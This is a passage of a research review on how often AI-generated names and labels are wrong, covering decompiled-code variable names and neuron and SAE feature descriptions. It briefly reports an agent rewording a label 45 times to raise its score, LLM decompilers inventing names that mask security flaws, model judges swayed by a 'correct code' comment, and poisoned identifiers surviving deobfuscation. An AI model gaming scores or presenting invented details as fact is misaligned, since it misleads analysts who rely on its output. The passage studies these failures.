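Pal and colleagues removed duplicate functions before they trained and tested their own system, VarBERT. They trained it on 5.2 million functions of ordinary C source code before training it on decompiled code. On programs compiled at a common optimisation level, it recovered about 54% of variable names when a program's functions could be split between the training and test data. This fell to 40–42% when they kept all of a program's functions in one set or the other. Functions in the same program tend to share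 vocabulary and conventions, so training on some of them makes it easier to predict names in the others. VarBERT also picks whole names from a fixed list, so it cannot produce a name that occurs only in the test programs. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites a 2021 figure of up to 84.15% for an early version of VarBERT.

The hardest test is recovering names that never appear in training. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 22.8% on such names for GenNM, a system that generates names instead of choosing them from a list. The best earlier system scored 17.3%.

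Credit for placeholder names can also inflate a score. Decompilers often create variables that the programmer never wrote and give them names like `v2`. On Pal and colleagues' data, DIRTY, a successor to DIRE, scored 38.0% when it got credit for leaving these names unchanged and 18.55% when it didn't.

Researchers sometimes match a decompiled function to the wrong piece of source code, so a correct name counts as an error. Koller and Schmidt ran eight checks on each match, and the share of functions that passed all of them fell from 87.2% at the lowest optimisation level to 65.9% at the highest. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) avoids this problem in a related setting, code whose names a tool has deliberately scrambled. Its researchers record each replacement as the tool makes it, so they know which original name belongs where.

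### Equivalent, vague and false names

A name that doesn't match the reference name may be equivalent to it, vaguer than it, or false. An equivalent name does an analyst no harm, a vaguer one usually slows the analyst down, and a false one can lead to a wrong conclusion about the program. An accuracy score counts all three equally as errors.

In an example from Won and colleagues, a model renamed the variables in a program that adds two integers. It changed `number1` and `number2` to `num1` and `num2`, which are equivalent and earned credit. It changed `argc` to `count` and got no credit, although `argc` is short for "argument count". It named the variable that holds the sum `index`, which is false because the program never uses it as an index. The model scored 0.5 for variable names, and that score does not distinguish `count` from `index`.

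A wrong name can also look sensible. Lacomis and colleagues show a function that opens a file and has a parameter called `is_private`, which DIRE named `create`. When the parameter is zero, the function opens the file normally. Otherwise it requires write mode and, if the file is new, lets only its owner read and write it. Write mode creates a missing file in both cases, so the parameter controls who can access the file. An analyst who saw `create` could easily miss that.

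VarBERT's mistakes are more often harmless. When the original name was `buffer`, it predicted `buffer` 59% of the time, `buf` 9% and `data` 3%. When the original was `position`, it sometimes predicted `pos`. It also often predicted `len` for `srcsize`, and whether that is harmless depends on the code, because a size in bytes is not always a length in elements. *SK2Decompile* (2025) reports that an earlier model replaced a program's specific types `Table` and `Entry` with a generic structure called `_glist`.

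Partial credit does not reliably separate these outcomes. The last pair in the table below is invented. The character error rate is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, divided by the length of the reference name, so lower is better.

| Reference name | Model's name | Outcome | Token F1 | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer` | `buf` | Equivalent | 0 | 50% |
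| `buffer` | `data` | Vague | 0 | 100% |
| `encrypt_file` | `decrypt_file` | False | 0.5 | 17% |

The false name scores highest on both measures, even though it means the opposite of what the function does. Ransomware analysts would much prefer an uninformative name like `buf` to a misleading one.

Accepting synonyms fixes the problem with `buf` but not the one with `decrypt_file`. In Won and colleagues' worked example of their scoring method, the reference is `extract_trim_name` and the model's answer is `get_file_name`. They accept `get` as a synonym of `extract`, count `name` as a match and treat `trim` as missing, but they don't count `file` as an error, so the score is 0.8. The usual formula would count it, lowering $P$ to two thirds and the score to 0.67. If the name belonged to a person and not a file, `file` would be the most harmful word in the answer. Measures based on similarity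 of meaning may help less than hoped here, since words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts.

### Who has looked for false names

REFORGE, REBench and the main evaluations of DIRE and VarBERT do not count false names, and their scores can't be converted into such a count. For example, if 5% of names match the original exactly, almost any share of the other 95% could be false.

Decompilers also create extra variables that have no original name, so the names suggested for them can't be checked against a reference. In DIRE's data, the median function had five variables, three of which had an original name. DIRE suggested names for every variable, but Lacomis and colleagues scored only those with an original name. They acknowledge that the unscored names can mislead readers. For a temporary variable that holds `x + 5`, for example, the name `sum` would be helpful but `filename`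 would be misleading.

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering*, Pordanesh and Tan (2024) had GPT-4 rename functions and variables in 15 decompiled malware programs. They then rated each name by hand, out of 3, for how understandable it was and how well it fitted the rest of the code. Function names averaged 2.83 for understandability and 2.29 for fit, and the 69 variable names averaged 2.49 and 2.09. Fit scored lower in both cases, as one would expect if some names were clear but wrong. But an average of 2.29 could come from many slightly imprecise names or a few completely wrong ones, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

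*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) comes closest to counting wrong names. It examines models that rewrite a whole function, so they can invent things as well as rename them. The researchers flagged every type, structure field or called function whose name appeared in neither the decompiler's output nor the original source, then inspected 60 flagged outputs by hand. Of the flagged names, 12% were fabrications that referred to nothing in the program. The rest were new names for real things or references to different real things. Most often, the model had replaced one of the project's own macros or wrapper functions with a call to a standard library function.

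That 12% is a share of the suspicious names only and leaves out ordinary variables, so it is not the rate of false names in decompiled code. Some of the other 88% could also mislead. For example, a project might copy memory through its own function, which checks the length first. If a model replaces it with the standard `memcpy`, the code no longer shows the check, and an analyst may report a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

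There is plenty of research on this kind of rewriting, but little of it is about false names. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed methods that recover whole source code, leaving out those that only predict names. Their taxonomy classifies methods by how the developers prepared the model, whether it works in one pass or in a loop, how many roles it plays, what input it gets and what extra help it receives, but not by the errors the methods make. They found 53 measures in 22 papers, covering whether the recovered code compiles, how readable it is, and how closely it resembles the original in wording, structure, meaning and behaviour. Several measures compare names with the originals, and one uses a model's ratings of the names, but none counts the false ones.

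Kohli and colleagues then tested eight methods on 45,000 samples, made from 500 C functions compiled for nine processors with various settings. Readable code was often wrong. FidelityGPT improved readability the most, but only 35% of its functions compiled and behaved correctly in tests. Agent4Decompile, which uses compiler errors and test results to repair its code, reached 58% but barely improved readability. In a separate experiment on a smaller set, one round of compiler feedback raised the number of working functions by about a quarter but reduced the readability gain by 18%. But having the model review its own code improved both readability and correctness.

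A rewritten function can therefore have good names and wrong code. Renaming alone avoids this, because it leaves the decompiler's code as it was.

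## How often descriptions of neurons and features are wrong

Neurons and features have no reference names, so researchers test a label directly, usually by running the model on new text and checking whether the neuron or feature fires where the label implies it should. This gives error rates, which research on decompiled code mostly lacks. The rates range from 4% to about 50%, largely because researchers count different things as errors.

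### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

OpenAI published its 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 neurons with a score for each. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 descriptions (0.6%) scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a random 300 of these top-scoring descriptions.

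They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence, to look for cases where the neuron stayed inactive. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text matched the description, to look for cases where it didn't. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the invalid ones, which made up fewer than 5%.

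On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the items that fit its description, and only 50% of the items it fired on fit the description. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain real information.

The individual errors are odd, and nobody could guess them from the descriptions. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003. A third, supposedly for the names of scientists, mathematicians and artists, fired on "Einstein" but not on Stephen Hawking.

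The test was strict in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI based its descriptions on strong activations, and said only that a score above 0.8 meant the description covered most of what the neuron does at its most active. The strict threshold may explain errors where a neuron fired weakly on unrelated words, but it doesn't explain why one didn't fire on "Thursday".

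Some descriptions are also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and wording like "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues cite another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. They left ambiguous cases out of the test, so the error rates cover only cases where the meaning was reasonably clear.

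Among the 300 descriptions, those with higher scores from OpenAI were no more accurate, and the correlation between OpenAI's score and the new F1 score was -0.1. OpenAI's scores for all 300 fell between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect. OpenAI had also computed each score from just ten excerpts, too few to turn up many exceptions like Thursday.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggest. For example, the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers can run the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, record a neuron's activation, and copy that value into the 2023 run. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

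They did this for groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, about 80,000 descriptions in total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. In each task they changed a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions had the highest scores. This worked about as well as picking neurons at random, except for numbers, where the descriptions helped a little.

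Picking neurons by their measured activations worked much better than picking them by their descriptions. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the effect, so picking by description had missed neurons that mattered. But the researchers never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and even the useful subsets contained hundreds of neurons. Part of the problem is that a single neuron is a poor unit to describe, however good the labelling model is.

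### Fifty descriptions of SAE features

SAE features are supposed to be better units than neurons, and labelling models have improved since GPT-4. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the AI safety research programme SPAR, checked Claude Haiku 4.5's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Haiku had written them using Delphi, the software library behind EleutherAI's pipeline.

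They wrote their own description of each feature and judged the model's label against five requirements. The label had to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. A label that missed any requirement failed.

Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call a lack of sensitivity. They attribute this to the usual reliance on top-activating examples. Another seven described the inputs of features that make more sense as predictions of the next word. Feature 11, for example, activates when the next word is likely to relate to applications. Delphi doesn't show the labelling model which tokens a feature promotes, so the model had no direct evidence of this.

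Three labels were correct but hard to use. The label for feature 44 was an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges. The researchers needed only 14 words to say that the feature responds to times and dates in formal announcements of events.

Only two of the 50 labels were plainly false. Feature 36 fires on tokens that end in "u", but it was labelled "short substrings". Feature 6 was labelled as responding to the preposition "on", but it responds to nouns related to television. If many of its excerpts contained phrases like "on television", the label would have looked right to anyone who checked it against them.

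Only 4% of the labels were plainly false, so the 38% is not a rate of falsehood. With a sample of 50, the true rate of plainly false labels for this SAE could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Whether other labels count as false depends on what the reader needs from a label. Parkhamchuk and Payne say elsewhere that automated methods give "wrong explanations" for output-centric features. If those seven labels count as false, the rate rises to 18%, though such a label can still be right about where the feature fires. An auditor who needs to know both when a feature fires and what it does would have had trouble with 16 of the 50 labels, which are the 19 behind the 38% minus three that were only unclear.

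Mistakes like the one about "u" are probably common. Language models process tokens rather than individual letters, so they are bad at detecting spelling patterns. Most of the invalid test items that GPT-3.5 wrote for Huang and colleagues also involved spelling. Kim and colleagues have a separate category, "missed syntax", for labels that omit a shared word fragment or ending.

### Why the experts' descriptions scored lower

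Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to fix these failures with an AI agent that could look at weaker activations, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer the model, and write sentences meant to disprove its own hypothesis. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as the standard pipeline. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe features by hand, using Neuronpedia, test prompts and steering.

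They compared the three methods on 27 features. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the scoring model, which predicts a feature's behaviour from its label. In detection, the scoring model decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A third score compares the label with the passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

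| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The experts scored far lower than the automated pipeline, but nearly all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, where the scoring model has to apply the label's wording. On the embedding score, they were less than two points behind.

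Delphi's label for Feature 1 was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description scored 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. Yet it includes everything in Delphi's label, so anyone who applied it correctly would accept every passage with "so far" and catch some that the shorter label misses. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that the scoring model handled the extra conditions badly. Delphi's label lost almost nothing by leaving out "thus far" and "to date", presumably because few of the test passages contained them.

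The expert's description of feature 11 scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's, because the expert described the word that the feature anticipates. Detection only measures how well a description identifies the text on which the feature fires.

These cases show that a better description can get a worse score, but they don't prove that the experts' descriptions were better overall. The experts wrote their descriptions to meet the five requirements, so it isn't surprising that they did. One expert described feature 7 as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and that description scored 30.5% on detection, well below guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it held up when they tested it by hand, but it is still hard to know how much of such a result is due to the scoring model.

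They also offer another explanation for the scores, which is that the features themselves are hard to summarize. A feature's strongest activations often share a clear pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and look much noisier, so a short description that covers all of them may not exist. To test this, they grouped the features by how much of the total activation came from a single token. The best description from any method scored 91.6% on average where one token accounted for at least half, compared with 76.7% where no token accounted for even a tenth. The scores of Delphi and the agent were also closely correlated (0.81), so mostly the same features were hard for both.

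A bad score may come from the feature and not from its label, and the score alone doesn't show which is at fault. Kim and colleagues describe features that fire on unrelated text, and pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each fire on half of the vocabulary of mathematics.

The experts did worse than Delphi even on the five tidiest features, averaging 70.0% against Delphi's 89.5%, so untidy features can't explain the gap. Untidiness probably limits every method, and the scoring model also seems to penalise careful wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their evidence for the first claim weak, and 27 features is a small sample for either.

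The agent adapted to the scores too. On feature 7 it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its answer and gained two percentage points. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent.

Another way to test labels is to have people apply them. In *SAEExplainer*, three annotators each read labels for 50 features. For each feature, they saw two texts with similar meanings and had to pick the one that activates it. On average, they picked correctly for 43.67 features with labels from the paper's proposed method and 31.67 with labels from another method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would average 25. Even with the better labels, annotators picked the wrong text about one time in eight, though these errors include the annotators' own mistakes.

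### The same sentence in another script

A label that describes content should hold in any language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one script to the other letter by letter without losing information. If a feature fires on a sentence in only one script, the difference can't come from the meaning or the choice of words.

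The test used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each sentence, and native speakers checked the results. The features came from Gemma 3 27B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their Neuronpedia labels. The study kept only features that fired on both the English original and the reworded Russian version of a sentence, then dropped those whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. The remaining features seemed to respond to meaning and were labelled that way.

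A miss means that the feature didn't fire on another version of the same sentence. Neuronpedia had labels for four of the model's 62 layers:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

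In layer 53, the features failed to fire on the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as on reworded English. They missed the Cyrillic versions 1.35 times as often as the Latin-script ones. The labels didn't indicate any of this. For example, one feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Labels written by a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave almost the same ratio between the scripts (1.36), so the gap doesn't depend on which of the two models wrote the labels.

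The likely cause is that the training data contains different amounts of text in each language. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin script more often than Cyrillic. Miss rates were higher for the languages and scripts that are less common on the web. The gap was even wider in the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, where features in the deepest tested layer missed 5.9% of reworded English sentences and 53.8% of Serbian ones.

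The fourfold difference is probably an overestimate. The test included only features that fired on English and Russian, which favours those languages, so the study treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used to choose the features.

The test also checks only the last token of each sentence. The sentence about mice ends with "he added", so a feature that fired on "mice" but not on the last token would count as a miss. Cyrillic text splits into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin script, so the last token may be a different piece of the last word. Differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the active features overlapped between scripts. That suggests tokenization isn't the main cause of the misses, although the check covered all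 active features rather than these misses in particular.

The author also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's top-activating examples, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and the demands of prisoners. The miss rate therefore includes both features that respond to the labelled concept in only some languages and labels that capture only part of what the feature responds to.

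### Twelve features that nobody managed to name

The worst result comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), in which Spangher, Huang and colleagues trained a language model to predict which short stories would get the most upvotes on a Reddit writing forum. The model predicted upvotes better than a long list of written criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud". To find out what else it had learned, they trained an SAE on its activations over 7,008 stories and found 194 features that tracked the part of its predictions that the criteria couldn't explain.

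Each of the twelve strongest features got a description based on the stories that activated it most. The descriptions included "immediate in-medias-res opening", "domestic subversion via intimate voice" and "alien-POV human-exceptionalism reveal". A language model then scored every story on how well it fitted each description. If a description is accurate, the stories that fit it best should also activate the feature most.

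For eleven of the twelve features, the rank correlation between the description's fit to a story and the feature's activation on it was between 0.00 and 0.11. The twelfth reached 0.24. A correlation of 1 would mean that fit and activation rank the stories in the same order, and 0 that the two rankings are unrelated. Adding all twelve descriptions to the list of criteria barely improved its predictions, from 0.667 to 0.674 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

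These descriptions are wrong but worded confidently. Knowing that a story fits "domestic subversion via intimate voice" barely helps you predict whether the feature is active, even though the description is much more specific than "short substrings" and sounds like something a perceptive critic might notice.

Spangher and colleagues conclude only that the labelling step failed. Someone might still find the right words for these features. They are also unusually hard to label, because the researchers chose them for capturing what the written criteria had missed. A whole story has so many properties that a handful of top examples will nearly always share one by chance.

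A low correlation could mean that the description was wrong or that the model applied it badly. In a separate exercise, Spangher and colleagues took 89 descriptions of what certain texts had in common and turned each into a measurement, using either a language model or a simple text pattern. When they checked the results by hand, only 47 measured what they were supposed to. One, meant to detect jokes that regular readers would find lazy or overused, flagged 99% of all jokes. Still, a wrong description seems the more likely explanation for something as concrete as a story that opens in the middle of the action.

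### What each study counted

A feature's label has to hold for any text the model might read, while a function's name only has to match one piece of code. The error rate for labels therefore depends on which texts the researchers try, and on whether they count omissions, missing effects and bad writing as errors. *FADE* (2025), a framework that grades descriptions on four separate measures, found that labelling methods built around a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. The figures below measure different things, and only the 4% figure counts labels that were plainly false.

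| Study | Labels tested | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | The neuron doesn't fire on something that fits | 36% |
| | | The neuron fires on something that doesn't fit | 50% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 50 labels for Gemma 2 2B features | The label misses any of five requirements | 38% |
| | | The label is plainly false | 4% |
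| *SAEExplainer* | Labels for 50 features, from two methods | A person with the label picks the wrong text out of two | 13% and 37% |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Labels about meaning, layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B | The feature doesn't fire at the end of a sentence with the same meaning | 7% in reworded English, 30% in Serbian |
| Spangher and colleagues | 12 descriptions of features in a story-rating model | How well stories fit the description hardly follows the activation (rank correlation of 0.11 or less) | 11 of 12 |

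## Whether a name comes from the code or from the model's expectations

A labelling model can work out a name from what the code does, or it can supply the usual name for code of that kind. For example, a model that names a function `binary_search` may have traced how the function halves the range at each step, or it may have recognised the code's general shape and recalled the usual name. Both methods give the right name if the function is a binary search, but if it only looks like one, the recalled name is wrong, and a reader can't tell that from the name alone.

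In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 describe two versions of a function named `get_min`. The original returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element at the front. The altered version returned the last element. GPT-4 described both as returning the smallest element.

A correct name doesn't show where it came from either. In a pilot for *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), Muhammad Asjad saw a model recover the name `n` for the parameter of a Fibonacci function. The model may have analysed the function, or it may have remembered what textbooks call that parameter. A model that remembers the original code can restore it however much the compiler has changed it, and this can look like skill at repairing code.

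Some researchers therefore test models on code too new to be in the training data, as in *More Context, Mixed Results*, which uses recently created repositories. This prevents a model from recalling the particular function, but it may still default to `index` in any loop and `total` for any sum.

### Scrambling a function to see which names survive

Asjad tested where names come from by damaging the decompiled code and checking whether the names got worse. Asjad calls the naming ability that remains the "memorization floor."

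The experiment used 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones. Asjad wrote the new functions after fixing the analysis plan and kept them unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training. For each function, Asjad compiled and stripped the program, decompiled it with Ghidra and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to add descriptive names, types and comments to the output. Asjad then asked it to do the same for two altered versions of Ghidra's output.

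One of the textbook functions counts the vowels in a piece of text. This is the first line of its loop in each version, slightly simplified:

```
/* Ghidra's output */
for (local_c = 0; param_1[local_c] != '\0'; local_c++)

/* Renamed consistently */
for (param_1 = 0; cVar1[param_1] != '\0'; param_1++)

/* Scrambled */
for (local_10 = 0; local_10[local_10] != '\0'; cVar1 = FUN_00101169 + 1)
```

In Ghidra's output, `local_c` is the position in the text. It starts at zero and goes up by one until the loop reaches the zero character that ends a C string. The second version swaps the placeholders consistently, so the position is `param_1` everywhere and a patient reader can still follow the loop. It loses the hints in Ghidra's prefixes, such as `param_` for an argument. In the scrambled version, Asjad replaced each occurrence of a placeholder separately and at random. The loop sets one variable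 to zero and advances another, so readers can't tell which one holds the position.

Asjad measured the damage by checking whether pairs of places that referred to the same variable still had the same name. Consistent renaming preserved every pair. In a first check, scrambling preserved 28% of them, close to the 32% expected by chance. An early draft of the paper lacked this check and reported a result about scrambled code when the experiment had only renamed the variables consistently.

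For the vowel counter, Claude produced almost the same names every time:

| Original name | From Ghidra's output | From consistently renamed code | From scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `text` | `str_ptr` | `str_ptr` | `str` |
| `count` | `vowelCount` | `vowel_count` | `vowel_count` |
| `i` | `index` | `index` | `index` |
| `c` | `currentChar` | `current_char` | `current_char` |

Asjad scored each name by how close its embedding was to that of the original name. Identical names score 1, but unrelated names score well above 0. Asjad therefore calculated a chance baseline by comparing the names a model gave to one function with the original names from other functions. The table shows how far the names beat that baseline when the input was intact:

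| Source of the names | New functions | Textbook functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra's placeholders | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.072 | +0.110 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.105 | +0.137 |

These margins are larger than they look, because even synonyms that Asjad wrote by hand, such as `counter` for `count`, scored only about 0.43. That is 0.17 to 0.20 above Claude's chance baseline, and Claude's names covered about a third of that gap on the new functions and two thirds on the textbook ones.

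Scrambling made almost no difference. On the new functions, it changed the gain in naming by 0.001 (95% interval -0.026 to 0.026). In a later run on all 20 new functions, the change was -0.001 (-0.034 to 0.030). Asjad also estimated the separate effects of losing the prefixes and losing track of the variables, on both sets of functions and with both models. All twelve comparisons were consistent with no effect.

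### What the models could still see

These results don't show that the models ignored the code. Scrambling changes only the placeholders and leaves the arithmetic, comparisons, function calls, constants, loops and branches intact. A vowel counter has to test for particular letters, which were presumably still in the scrambled code, so Claude could have worked out `vowel_count` from them without remembering anything. Asjad acknowledges that the models may have named variables from the operations alone.

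The experiment could also have missed a sizeable contribution from following the variables. Asjad says it can't detect contributions smaller than 0.056, which is most of the 0.072 by which Claude's names for the new functions beat chance. Even the interval from the full run allows a contribution of 0.030, about two fifths of that margin. Asjad had calculated a tighter limit of 0.039 from the first run, but lost the result files and had to repeat the work. The same inputs then gave 0.056.

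The two sets of functions were small, and Asjad used one compiler, one decompiler and one type of processor. Asjad also knew the hypothesis when writing the new functions, and might unintentionally have chosen names that were hard to guess.

None of Asjad's six preregistered hypotheses was confirmed. One was refuted, two remained undecided, and three couldn't be tested because a tool for comparing program behaviour didn't work well on Ghidra's output. Asjad planned the scrambling test with five functions per set, but with five pairs the chosen statistical test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Asjad added the remaining functions later.

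The results weakly suggest that familiarity helps. Both models did better on the textbook functions than on the new ones, and Claude's gain over Ghidra's placeholders was about twice as large on the textbook set. But the registered tests of that difference gave p-values of about 0.08.

A model seems able to write equally good names whether or not anyone could follow the variables in its input, so an analyst can't take sensible names as evidence that the model traced how the variables are used.

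### Changing the operations and keeping the names

Asjad suggests a further test of whether a name comes from the code's operations or the model's expectations, which is to change what the code does but keep the names. Khatib and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary Python code. They made small changes that altered a program's behaviour, asked a model to explain both versions, and checked whether a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations.

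GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 explained 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs. GPT-4's explanations revealed the change 49.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2's revealed it 85.3% of the time. Some of the misses were summaries too general to mention the altered step, but they didn't describe it wrongly. In other cases, the model described the standard algorithm instead of the altered code. For example, when the researchers deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, GPT-4 still explained that the code increments the index.

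Text in the program also misled GPT-4. One function printed customers' names and wallet balances. The researchers changed it to print the contents of the customers' shopping carts but left the word "Wallet" in the output, and GPT-4 still described wallet balances. The original names also stayed in the code, so these tests can't always show whether GPT-4 relied on those names or on what it expected the algorithm to do.

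GPT-5.2 did much better, and in more than 48% of the cases where it detected a change, it described the code as wrong. But most of these programs were single functions. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several threads at once. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.2 on those.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, did the reverse and removed meaningful names from code without changing its behaviour. A model judge scored GPT-4o's summaries of whole Python classes at 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. On solutions to programming-contest problems, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Contest code uses short names anyway, and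 its algorithms are often recognisable from their structure.

Asjad's functions are closer to the contest problems. A vowel counter can be identified from its code, but little in a grid update shows that the program is Minesweeper. The scrambling result may therefore not hold for large programs whose purpose is hard to recognize without knowledge from outside the code.

Le and colleagues also found direct signs of recall when they gave models familiar programs with new inputs and asked for the output. On the contest problems, GPT-4o gave the answer to the old input in 13 cases. That fell to five when they replaced the names in the code with confusing strings, and to two when they used misleading names. The familiar names evidently helped the model recall the old answer.

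### Readable code as a misleading signal

Refined code looks good whether or not its names are right. In Asjad's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the usefulness of each listing without being told whether it was Ghidra's output or the refined code. For the textbook functions, Ghidra's output averaged 1.46 out of 5 and the refined code 4.89. For the new functions, the average rose from 1.23 to 4.92, although the names had improved only about half as much as in the textbook functions. Readability scores also stayed near the maximum when the input was scrambled.

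The size of that improvement is uncertain because the judge was a model from the same company as Claude Sonnet 5. Asjad asked one volunteer with no reverse-engineering experience to rate 20 pairs of listings. The volunteer gave Ghidra's output 3.00 and the refined code 4.25, while the model gave the same listings 1.30 and 4.75. Both rated the refined code higher, but the model's gap was 2.8 times the volunteer's.

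Model judges can respond to superficial features of code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models whether programs were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 80.7% of the incorrect Python programs, but only 65.3% after the researchers added a comment reading "correct code", and 69.0% after they replaced the variable names with long random strings. Refined code has longer names and more comments than Ghidra's output, so a similar bias could affect its usefulness ratings, although these are older models and judging correctness isn't the same as rating usefulness.

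*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* shows how a tidier listing can be less faithful. A decompiler might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four bytes stored 40 bytes after the address in `a1`. An analyst can see from this that the purpose of those bytes is unknown. A model that turns the expression into ordinary C has to supply a field name and a type that the binary doesn't contain. If it writes `user->balance`, the analyst can no longer tell from the listing that the purpose was unknown.

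The researchers ran the rewritten code and the original on the same inputs to compare their behavior. With LLM4Decompile, a model that rewrites Ghidra's output, the share of 291 library functions that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original on every test input fell from 74% to 62%. Across all the systems tested, 53% of the compiled rewrites that introduced a new field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those that introduced none. Difficult functions may lead to both the additions and the changed behavior, although the gap persisted among functions of similar length.

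The researchers also tested 287 functions with known security flaws. In 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on an input that crashed the original. An analyst who tested only the rewritten code could miss the flaw. No crashes disappeared this way in Ghidra's own output, although only 30% of it compiled, compared with 64% of LLM4Decompile's. None disappeared with a more conservative system either, which edited Ghidra's output in place and kept most of its placeholders.

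### Wrong names that were already in the file

A model may also keep a wrong name from its input. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn hard-to-read JavaScript into clear code. The model often kept wrong names that were already in the files, even though its comments described the operation correctly. For example, it kept the name `attraction` for the strength of a force that pushes points apart, beside a comment about repulsion. This combination appeared in 15 of the 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked for it.

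The model had evidently analyzed the operation correctly, so poor analysis can't explain the wrong name. Telling it to check the names against the calculations didn't help in any of 12 runs. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, it kept `attraction` in only one of five runs.

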